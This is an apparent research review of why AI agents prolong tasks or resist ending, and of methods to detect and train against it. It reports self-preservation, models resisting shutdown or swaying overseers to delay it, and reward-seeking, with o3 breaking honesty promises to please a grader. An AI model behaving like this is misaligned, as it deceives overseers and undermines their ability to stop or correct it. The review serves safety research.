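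The theorem is also about options in general rather than survival. It implies that a robot usually won't idle forever in any one chosen spot, for the same reason that it usually won't end up shut down. The difference is that the robot can pass through the spot and leave. If finishing a task brings a new one, the finish isn't a terminal state, so this argument gives the agent no reason to delay.

### Does the theorem apply to trained agents?

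A common objection is that trained networks are not optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. Designers choose rewards for a purpose, and many deliberately choose from the minority that favour finishing. For example, if every step subtracts 1 until the task is done and nothing follows, an agent that works forever averages −1 per step, while one that finishes averages 0 in the long run. A count of possible reward functions therefore doesn't give the probability that a real agent will avoid finishing.

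Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They still expect their main conclusions to apply, partly because researchers keep trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to an agent that can choose shutdown in a new situation. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting, and leaves all other rewards fixed. It still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever reward it has learned, but a network that has only picked up habits may not act as if it were maximising any reward function.

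The theory gives designers good reason not to assume that a capable agent will stop willingly if they never rewarded it for stopping. But it does little to explain why today's agents take extra steps on ordinary tasks, where the reward usually comes from finishing.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished between them by changing what models believed about the grader.

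The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. They left the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise the test.

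The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

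On 14 coding tests, later versions were also generally more likely to follow the grader's style preferences over those of users or developers, for example on whether to use double quotes, though the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

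*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the paper's toy mathematical model, enough training diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

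If a model succeeds in 1,000 episodes of one environment, training can reinforce a habit that works only there up to 1,000 times. If those successes are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each such habit at most 10 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy of working out what the grader rewards up to 1,000 times. Researchers may soon be able to test such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

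Neither the o3 experiments nor the framework directly measures whether agents prolong episodes. In the honesty test, seeking reward pushed the model to complete its task rather than delay. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, agents would probably prolong tasks mainly when they believe a grader rewards the extra work. An agent that believed its grader valued speed might instead stop too early.

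### Training agents to be neutral about length

Some frontier models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, so researchers have looked for ways to train against this. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown. The agent should choose at random between longer and shorter runs, then do as well as it can in the run it chose.

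*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small grids where an agent collects coins. In one example, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that delays shutdown by one step. It can reach a coin worth 4 if it presses the button, but only one worth 2 if it doesn't. When trained with an ordinary reward, the agent learns to press the button every time.

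The alternative reward makes repeating the same length less profitable. The agent plays the same grid many times, and on run number i it receives

reward = (c/m) × λ^(a − (i − 1)/k).

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the 2-point coin in a short run worth as much as the 4-point coin in a long one. In the exponent, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length and k is the number of lengths available, so the exponent measures how far the agent has exceeded an even split between lengths. The constant λ, which is separate from the discount factor γ, was 0.9 in the grid experiments.

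After nine long runs in a row, collecting the best coin gives a reward of 0.9^4.5, or 0.62, in a tenth long run and 1.61 in a short run. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and always take the best coin available.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids they had not seen in training. *Neutrality* is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

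| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, reward for varying length | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, reward for varying length | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The new reward made agents far more neutral, but not perfectly neutral. On a single grid, a score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time. The agents were also more useful on new grids, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

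However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this measure of usefulness is relative to the length of the run. In the example grid, a perfectly neutral agent that always takes the best available coin scores 1 for usefulness but collects an average of 3 points, while an agent that always presses the button collects 4. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which they plan to test.

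### Does neutrality carry over to language models?

Cullen and colleagues first tried the method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In a test where the model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. But the model had only two options, so 47 per cent is close to the result of choosing at random.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later paper from the project, describes a stronger test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training used 2,048 written scenarios, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long one. On new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5 to 48.7 per cent, and Llama's fell from 78.9 to 50.2 per cent. Both models still almost always avoided the bad options.

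The researchers then tested whether the models would give up points to delay shutdown. For example, a short run might score 2 and a long run 10, with each equally likely, for an expected score of 6. If giving up 1 point raises the chance of a long run to 90 per cent, the scores become 1 and 9, but the expected score rises to 8.2. An agent that maximises its expected score would give up the point, but a neutral agent would not, because doing so lowers its score at each length.

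After training, the average probability of paying to delay shutdown fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Both models ended well below 50 per cent, so random choice can't explain these results. Paying was the most likely choice in more than half of the scenarios for each model before training, and in fewer than 1 per cent afterwards.

In control tests, Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at each length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant even then, so it may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown in general. The models were also tested on written choices, not on long tasks in which an agent acts step by step.

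Neutrality about length, meaning the time until shutdown, doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish its task on time. But within a run of fixed length, the agent can still prefer to finish early, and *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* notes that designers can encourage this with the discount factor γ.

In many current harnesses, however, finishing the task also ends the run. A perfectly neutral agent would then choose at random between finishing now and finishing later, even if the extra steps achieved nothing. The method is better suited to an agent that stays available after finishing a task, since finishing doesn't shut it down.

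## How can needless prolonging be detected?

Developers can't tell from an episode's length whether the extra steps were useful. They can look for needless steps in training logs and finished trajectories, test for them by changing the conditions of a run, or check for them while the agent is working.

### What training logs can show

Developers often judge training by the average return. Plotting the success rate, return and episode length separately can reveal an agent that gets more reward by taking longer. The invented figures below are for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0.02 for each tool call.

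| Training update | Success rate | Average tool calls | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 61% | 25 | 1.11 |
| 400 | 60% | 35 | 1.30 |

The return rises by 44 per cent, but the agent completes no more tasks than before. The whole gain comes from 20 extra calls, each of which adds 0.02.

Longer episodes with a flat success rate can also have harmless causes. If training moves on to harder tasks as the agent improves, episodes get longer and a flat success rate can hide real progress. If the reward includes partial credit, the agent may be getting further on tasks it still fails. A larger step budget also lengthens failed episodes.

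A developer can separate these causes by testing saved versions of the agent on the same tasks with the same budget and plotting each part of the reward separately. Successful and failed episodes need separate length curves, because the average length can rise when only the failures get longer. If successful episodes on the same tasks keep getting longer and the extra return comes from per-step rewards, the reward is the likely cause. When the reward is learned from demonstrations, a pair of tasks with opposite reward signs, as in *DERAIL*, can reveal the bias before the main training run.

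If an agent's only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, without discounting, its average return equals its success rate, so needless prolonging can show up only in the episode-length curve.

### Finding the extra steps in a finished run

A developer has to examine an agent's trajectories to find out which steps were needless. Bi and colleagues built a tool called AgentScope that checks for termination misses and step loops, among other faults. It first converts a trajectory into a graph that records each step's purpose, action and result. To detect a termination miss, it finds the step that produced the final answer and uses a language model to check whether the agent kept acting afterwards.

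The language model detects step loops by comparing each group of steps with the one before it. This check requires so many comparisons that it was the tool's slowest, at about 85 seconds per trajectory.

Bi and colleagues give no separate accuracy for termination misses or loops. Across all types of failure, the step AgentScope identified matched the human annotators' choice in 22 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset and the language model. The researchers also inserted known faults into 303 successful runs, and AgentScope identified the type of fault correctly in 42 to 46 per cent of them. Every inserted fault made the task fail, so this test shows little about agents that succeed and then waste steps.

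Some of the disagreement with human annotators is over which step to label as the failure. In one run, the annotators marked step 4, where a web-browsing agent opened a page of search results but extracted nothing. Bi and colleagues argue that the decisive failure came later, at steps such as 11 and 15, when the agent kept clicking on the same page.

People also disagree with each other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the errors in 42 trajectories and agreed on 87 per cent of their yes-or-no decisions. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47. A language model's average kappa with the two people was 0.54. A low match with one person's labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean a detector is poor.

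### Why step counts mislead

A developer can also divide the number of steps an agent took by the number in the shortest known solution. An agent that takes 18 steps on a task with a six-step solution has a ratio of 3. This ratio works well if the task is clear from the start, but it is unfair if the agent has to search, because whoever wrote the solution already knew where to look. A programmer who knows which line contains a bug might fix it in two steps, but an agent has to find the line first. Shorter successful attempts by the same agent at the same task are a fairer reference.

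A plain step count is worse because it doesn't distinguish hard tasks from bad runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. It measures predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

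In one example, a coding agent attempts two tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the harder task as risky, without looking at any of the runs, has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

The length of a run has the same weakness. The researchers examined a coding agent's repeated attempts at a set of tasks. How long a run had lasted after one to ten turns helped predict failure when they pooled all the tasks, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, when they compared attempts at the same task. They were predicting failure, not needless steps, but an alarm for needless steps based on length could likewise mostly flag hard tasks.

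### Cutting a run short or changing its budget

A more direct test is to stop a run early and grade the work so far. If it is already correct, the agent didn't need the later steps to complete the task.

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) applied this test to Search-R1, the search-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Before each of 523 searches on 200 questions, a separate prompt was used to get an answer based on the documents found so far. That answer didn't go back into the run, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next. The agent already had a correct answer before 143 of the searches, or 27 per cent.

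On ten questions, the agent could have answered correctly earlier but ended with a wrong answer. Stopping at the best point for each question would have raised accuracy from 46.5 to 51.5 per cent. A fixed limit on searches would not have achieved this gain, because accuracy was 34 per cent after one search, 43 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three.

This test relies on hindsight, so some of the extra searches may have been reasonable checks. An early correct answer can also be a lucky guess. A developer can reduce this second problem by requesting several answers at each point and finding when they become consistently correct.

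*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg et al., 2026) applied a similar method to seven agents that research difficult questions. Most came close to their final accuracy after a few rounds of searching. In one run, the agent could have answered at round 8 but continued to round 23. Two agents, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR, kept improving gradually, so stopping them after a few rounds would have lowered their accuracy.

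Changing the budget tests whether an agent stops because of its progress or because its budget is running out. Suppose an agent with a 10-step budget usually answers at step 8. If it still answers at about step 8 with a 20-step budget, the budget probably isn't making it stop. If it answers at about step 18, it is probably waiting until the budget has nearly run out, as the smaller models did when Zhang and colleagues doubled their budget in the broken-tool experiment. The developer also needs to check how the longer runs end, because an agent that never chooses the finish action will use up a larger budget too.

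### Asking agents how far they have got

During a live run, there is no final result yet from which to judge the agent's steps in hindsight. The simplest alternative is to have the agent report its progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated customer-service tasks. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag that showed whether it was still preparing, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

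Of eleven models that attempted the full set of telecom tasks, four usually left out the tag. Among those that included it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right 91 to 99 per cent of the time before they had changed anything and 87 to 89 per cent after completion, but only 6 to 12 per cent partway through. For the five models that were least accurate partway through, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong tags at that point named an earlier stage, and the rest marked the task as complete.

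Some newer models had the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 tagged the stage correctly 74 to 100 per cent of the time partway through a task, but only 48 to 64 per cent once it was complete. All their wrong tags on completed tasks named an earlier stage, so a harness that relied on them would have kept those tasks running.

This may partly reflect caution. Except in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, these models rarely reported completion until the customer indicated that the problem was solved. An agent could reasonably wait for that confirmation, even though the task already counted as complete in the simulated system.

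### Reading the model's internal state

A model's internal activity may contain information that is missing from its messages. Researchers look for it by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something about the run from the numbers inside the model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a model's intermediate answers to maths and logic problems were correct. A probe's AUROC was usually above 0.7 on the kind of problem it was trained on, and above 0.9 for one large model on contest maths. Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough cut the number of tokens by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. The probes transferred less well between subjects. For one model, probes trained on maths had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic problems.

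A probe can also predict which answer the model will eventually give, whether or not it is correct. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before its written reasoning revealed a choice. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, along with the written reasoning.

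Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe was 95 per cent confident saved 68 per cent of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On the science questions, a threshold of 80 per cent saved half the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. This kind of probe shows when more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

Both studies tested models that answer questions without tools. For agents, *Claim Laundering* (2026) examined whether models could tell if an agent's last step had taken effect when the record listed the step as successful either way. Probes of the models' internal states reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the models' own scores, so the internal states contained evidence of failure that the scores didn't fully reflect.

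Predicting how a run will end is harder. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two coding models to predict the outcome after one to ten turns. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. This is compatible with the better results for intermediate answers, because so early in a run, the agent may not yet have made the mistake that decides the outcome.

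### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

Even a fairly accurate warning may be too weak to justify ending a run, because some of the runs it stops would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a warning must be by replaying recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget. Stopping flagged runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when the warning's AUROC among attempts at the same task reached 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

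Warnings became more accurate later in a run, but were less accurate for stronger agents. Across 17 models, their AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Using the budget on tasks the agent was more likely to solve worked much better than stopping runs early, and solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as giving every task an equal turn.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a predictor that stops a run only when it is confident of the outcome. On two benchmarks, it stopped 45 and 37 per cent of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly in 84 and 90 per cent of those, and saved 20 and 16 per cent of all steps. However, these figures combine different tasks, so some of the accuracy may come from identifying which tasks are hard. The predictor also stops runs that it predicts will succeed. This saves computing time when the aim is only to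 estimate a success rate, but a user still needs the agent to finish the work.

The way developers label training data can make a monitor more likely to confuse hard tasks with bad runs. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor that reads the last three steps of a run. The paper labels every stretch of a failed run "abort", including early steps that may have been sensible. If most runs on a hard task fail, the monitor could learn to treat a normal start to that task as a warning.

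### Good judgement, higher costs

A controller can judge runs fairly well and still make an agent worse value. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on terminal tasks. The harness consulted a controller every ten steps, after repeated failures, when the agent seemed to make no progress, and whenever the agent tried to finish. The controller could let the agent continue, advise it to investigate or recover, or abandon the run. When the agent tried to finish, the controller could accept or request another check.

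The main controller was Jev 1.13, a small model built for such decisions, which cost about $0.00008 per decision. Vats compared it with fixed rules, the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and a placebo that made random choices at the same moments. The placebo made each choice about as often as Jev had on practice tasks. Each version attempted 21 tasks three times.

| Controller | Tasks passed (%) | Cost per attempt ($) | Requests for another check, per attempt |
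|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 0.177 | none |
| Fixed rules | 73.0 | 0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2 | 0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0 | 0.206 | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 71.4 | 0.156 | 0.33 |

Jev raised the cost of each task by an average of 19 per cent, while the observed pass rate did not change. The differences in pass rate between controllers could all be due to chance. With so few tasks, Jev's true effect on the pass rate could be anywhere from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 13.

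In a separate test on 53 attempts to finish, Jev was better at telling correct work from incorrect, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rules and 0.60 for Claude Haiku 5.5. But it underestimated how often the work was complete, giving it a 50 per cent chance on average when 87 per cent of those runs passed. It would have triggered another check in 29 cases, but the work was already correct in 23 of them.

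These extra checks explain only part of the additional cost of $0.029 per attempt, since only $0.011 of it came after Jev's first request to verify. The agent also took more steps in general, perhaps because Jev often advised it to investigate or recover.

No controller ever abandoned a run, although doing so was the option most likely to save money on hopeless tasks. All 15 attempts at one task, which involved getting the game *Doom* to run, continued until they reached a time or cost limit. A better controller would need to account for how often the agent is already right when it tries to finish, and to abandon hopeless runs.

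### Two ways to control a search

Search agents are easier to monitor because a controller can check what they have found. In *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026), a language model first lists the facts the question requires. After each round of searching, a small trained model compares the new sentences with the list, and the harness ends the search once the evidence supports every fact.

Roh and Han tested HALT on three sets of questions, using a 3-billion-parameter agent that ran to its limit of eight rounds on 78 to 88 per cent of the questions. HALT cut the number of rounds by 17, 18 and 2 per cent, with no significant loss of accuracy. When the researchers supplied ideal lists of facts from the datasets, the reductions rose to 37, 45 and 20 per cent, which means that much of the difficulty lies in writing the list.

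The same check can catch early stops. A larger agent with 7 billion parameters nearly always stopped by itself, but often before the evidence was complete. When the language model wrote the lists, making the agent continue in those cases raised overall accuracy by 2.8 to 7.1 percentage points.

HALT processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved. It was still faster because reading evidence takes less time than generating new searches. In a timed test, the average time per question fell from 47 to 41 seconds.

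Soudani and colleagues' Retrieval-Aware Agent Controller (RAAC) also tests whether the search is still finding anything new. After each round, it measures the share of documents the agent hasn't seen, how much of the question the evidence covers, and how far the latest query differs from the previous one. It also checks that the query is still relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then decides whether the agent should continue, try a very different query, or stop and answer. The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions.

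| Agent | Searches without RAAC | Searches with RAAC | Accuracy without RAAC (%) | Accuracy with RAAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 28.3 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 | 21.7 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 34.9 |
| ReAct | 35.3 | 25.4 | 35.7 | 39.1 |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 77.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

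On average, the agents made 14 fewer searches and their accuracy rose by 3 points. AgentCPM-Report, which tended to stop too early, searched more. But some of the improvement may come from Claude Sonnet 4.5's own queries and decisions, since it is a stronger model than some of the agents it controlled.

RAAC could also stop a run by mistake. In the BrowseComp-Plus runs it stopped, the agent had found fewer relevant documents than it did without RAAC on 18 per cent of questions, and more on 35 per cent.

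The two methods were tested on different agents and questions, so their savings aren't directly comparable. HALT is better suited to recognising finished work. If the evidence doesn't exist, its stopping condition is never met and the agent can continue to its limit. RAAC can stop or redirect a search that keeps returning the same documents. But if a broken tool returned a different irrelevant document each time, the search would still appear to be finding something new, and RAAC would have to rely on its measure of how much of the question the evidence covers.

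That measure, like HALT, depends on a good list of requirements. BrowseComp-Plus supplies such lists. For two other datasets, a language model had to write them, and Soudani and colleagues got better results there by leaving the measure out.

Even a model trained to detect needless searches can miss most of them. Luo trained a small model to recognise when Search-R1 had enough evidence, and tested it on 800 new questions. The small model removed only 3.7 per cent of searches, although the earlier test suggested that perfect timing could remove 25 per cent without losing any correct answers. It stopped the search early 69 times, including 27 times when the evidence didn't yet produce a correct answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, partly because Search-R1 would have got many of those 27 questions wrong anyway.

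## Which training changes teach agents to finish on time?

Most remedies make delay less rewarding. An agent can respond by finishing its work sooner, as the developer intends, or by giving up sooner. To tell which has happened, researchers have to measure how often the agent succeeds, how long its episodes last, and how often it stops before the work is done.

### Charging for every step

The simplest remedy is a step penalty. Suppose a correct result earns a reward of 1, and an agent has a 30 per cent chance of getting one if it works for another 40 steps. With a penalty of c per step, carrying on has an expected return of 0.3 − 40c. Giving up has a return of 0, so it is the better choice when c is above 0.0075.

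The penalty can be much higher for an easier task. With a 90 per cent chance of success and 10 steps left, giving up is the better choice only when c is above 0.09. At a penalty of 0.02, the easy task would therefore still be worth trying, but the hard one would not. If the agent can also submit a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right, the limit for the hard task falls from 0.0075 to 0.00625.

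Some developers let the agent take a number of steps for free. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to plan how to make a molecule from available chemicals. The agent repeatedly calls a model that proposes a single reaction, and after N calls it pays

penalty = min(0.3, 0.02 × max(0, N − 20)).

The penalty starts after the first 20 calls and reaches its maximum at 35. The cap protects an agent that needs a long search, but it also means that calls after the 35th add no further penalty.

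Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used a free allowance without a separate cap. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix faults in software, with a reward of 1 for a fix that passes the tests. Once an episode reaches a threshold of L steps, its reward changes by

(L − steps)/(T − L),

where T is the maximum number of steps. If L were 40 and T were 80, each step after the 40th would cost 0.025, and a fix submitted at step 80 would earn nothing. An agent at step 40 with a 30 per cent chance of success after 20 more steps would do better to submit whatever it had, because carrying on would have an expected return of −0.2.

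The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 20.5 to 35.7 per cent in the first stage of reinforcement learning and to 39.0 per cent in the second. In the second stage, which doubled the maximum number of steps, the agent ended more episodes by submitting, but its episodes also became longer. The researchers changed the difficulty of the problems and several other settings at the same time, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

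The researchers did not count premature submissions, although they warn that a reward based only on success encourages the agent to submit "at any cost", even when its fix is unlikely to work. A step penalty strengthens that incentive.

GRPO can also magnify a small penalty, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all ten attempts at a task fail, five short ones without a penalty and five long ones with a penalty of 0.05. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be with a penalty of 0.5. Training then favours short failures over long ones as strongly as it favours correct answers over wrong ones in an evenly split group. This is useful if the long failures were loops, but it can also teach the agent to fail quickly on tasks it can't yet solve.

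*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that handle images and text, limits this incentive by never letting the reward fall below zero. It penalises idling, looping and reaching the limit only in failed episodes. These penalties can cancel any partial credit the agent has earned, but they can't leave it with less than an agent that gives up at once and earns nothing.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that penalizing tool calls heavily early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help. Developers can reduce this risk by introducing the penalty later.

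### Discounting a correct result

Discounting also favours shorter episodes, but it doesn't charge for failure. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web and running code. If a correct episode has T steps and the result earns r, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i).

The last step receives the full reward, and earlier steps receive less the longer the episode continues after them. Moonshot AI doesn't report the value of γ it used. With γ = 0.95 and r = 1, the first step would receive 0.63 in a 10-step episode and 0.14 in a 40-step episode. An agent that already has the correct answer would receive 1 for finishing immediately and 0.95 for making one more check first.

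With this reward, giving up is never better than trying. A 30 per cent chance of success after another 40 steps is worth 0.3 × 0.95⁴⁰, or 0.039, which is still above zero. But the agent may guess too early, because an immediate answer with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth more, at 0.05.

Moonshot AI applies the discount only to correct episodes. If wrong answers receive a negative reward, discounting that reward would shrink the penalty on the early steps of a long failed episode and encourage the agent to delay its wrong answer.

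The score of Moonshot AI's agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. The agent took an average of 23 steps per task. Moonshot AI doesn't compare results with and without the discount or report how often the agent stopped early. The company also didn't aim only for short episodes. In a separate test, a method for discarding unneeded documents from the agent's context led it to take 30 per cent more steps and perform better.

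### When discounting leaves accuracy unchanged

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a discount shortens answers without reducing accuracy. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful answers have an average length of L tokens. When γ is close to 1, its expected discounted reward is approximately

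p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the part in square brackets also approaches 1, so the success rate p matters most. The paper proves that if a policy is best for every γ close enough to 1, it has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful answers.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies available. Suppose one policy is right 80 per cent of the time with 1,000-token answers, and another is right 78 per cent of the time with 500-token answers. The less accurate policy gets more discounted reward once 1 − γ is above about 0.00005. The theorem also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

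The researchers describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting in this setting, but the two differ when an attempt fails. A failed attempt has a reward of zero, which discounting doesn't change, whereas a penalty per token makes a long failure worse than a short one.

Tests of the idea used GRPO on maths problems that the models solved without tools. The discount applied only to the reward for correctness, and only for the tokens the model used to reason. When the discount covered the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required formatting or shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from a large number.

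The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount (%) | Accuracy with discount (%) | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
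| Qwen2.5-14B, olympiad problems | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

In all twelve comparisons, answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Changes in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +10 percentage points, with the largest gains on two small sets of contest problems. Ayoub and colleagues chose the strongest discount that didn't lower accuracy during training, so these results are for a well-tuned discount.

A stronger discount did lower accuracy in a separate test with Qwen3-1.7B. That test used values of 1 − γ no higher than 0.0000005, which would reduce the reward for a correct 500-token answer by only 0.025 per cent. Such small discounts probably had an effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies those small differences. Groups in which every answer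 is wrong still give no signal, so the discount doesn't teach the model to fail quickly, which a step penalty can do.

As another safeguard, the researchers penalized the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They didn't count early stops separately, although for a single answer most harmful ones would show up as lower accuracy.

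### Episodes that reach the limit

Developers also have to decide how to treat episodes that run out of budget. They can give such an episode a reward of zero, which discourages everything the agent did in it, or they can *mask* it, which means leaving its actions out of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the case for masking, which is that a cut-off attempt may contain many good steps that a reward of zero would also penalise.

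The choice affects what the agent learns about finishing. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix a fault. It submits a correct fix in three, submits a wrong one in three, and reaches the limit in two, although in one of those two it had already fixed the fault. The table shows the reward for each kind of attempt minus the group mean, before any division by the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

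| Treatment of cut-off attempts | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Cut off, fault fixed | Cut off, fault not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of zero | +0.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Masked and left out of the mean | +0.50 | −0.50 | no update | no update |
| Masked but counted in the mean as zero | +0.63 | −0.38 | no update | no update |
| Graded anyway, with half the reward | +0.56 | −0.44 | +0.06 | −0.44 |

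Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained a coding agent from Qwen3-32B and masked any episode that reached the limit on text length, steps or time. The agent could therefore earn reward only by deliberately submitting its work.

Together AI wanted to avoid rewarding agents for accidental fixes. An agent might fix a fault in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until the episode ends. If the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the pointless edits too. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work until it has good reason to submit.

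Masking seems to have made training more stable. In a comparison with a smaller model, it prevented or delayed a collapse in the training reward. But it didn't shorten episodes. In a run with masking, the agent wrote less text at each step but took more steps per episode. The main model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 per cent during training. Together AI doesn't report how often the agent submitted early.

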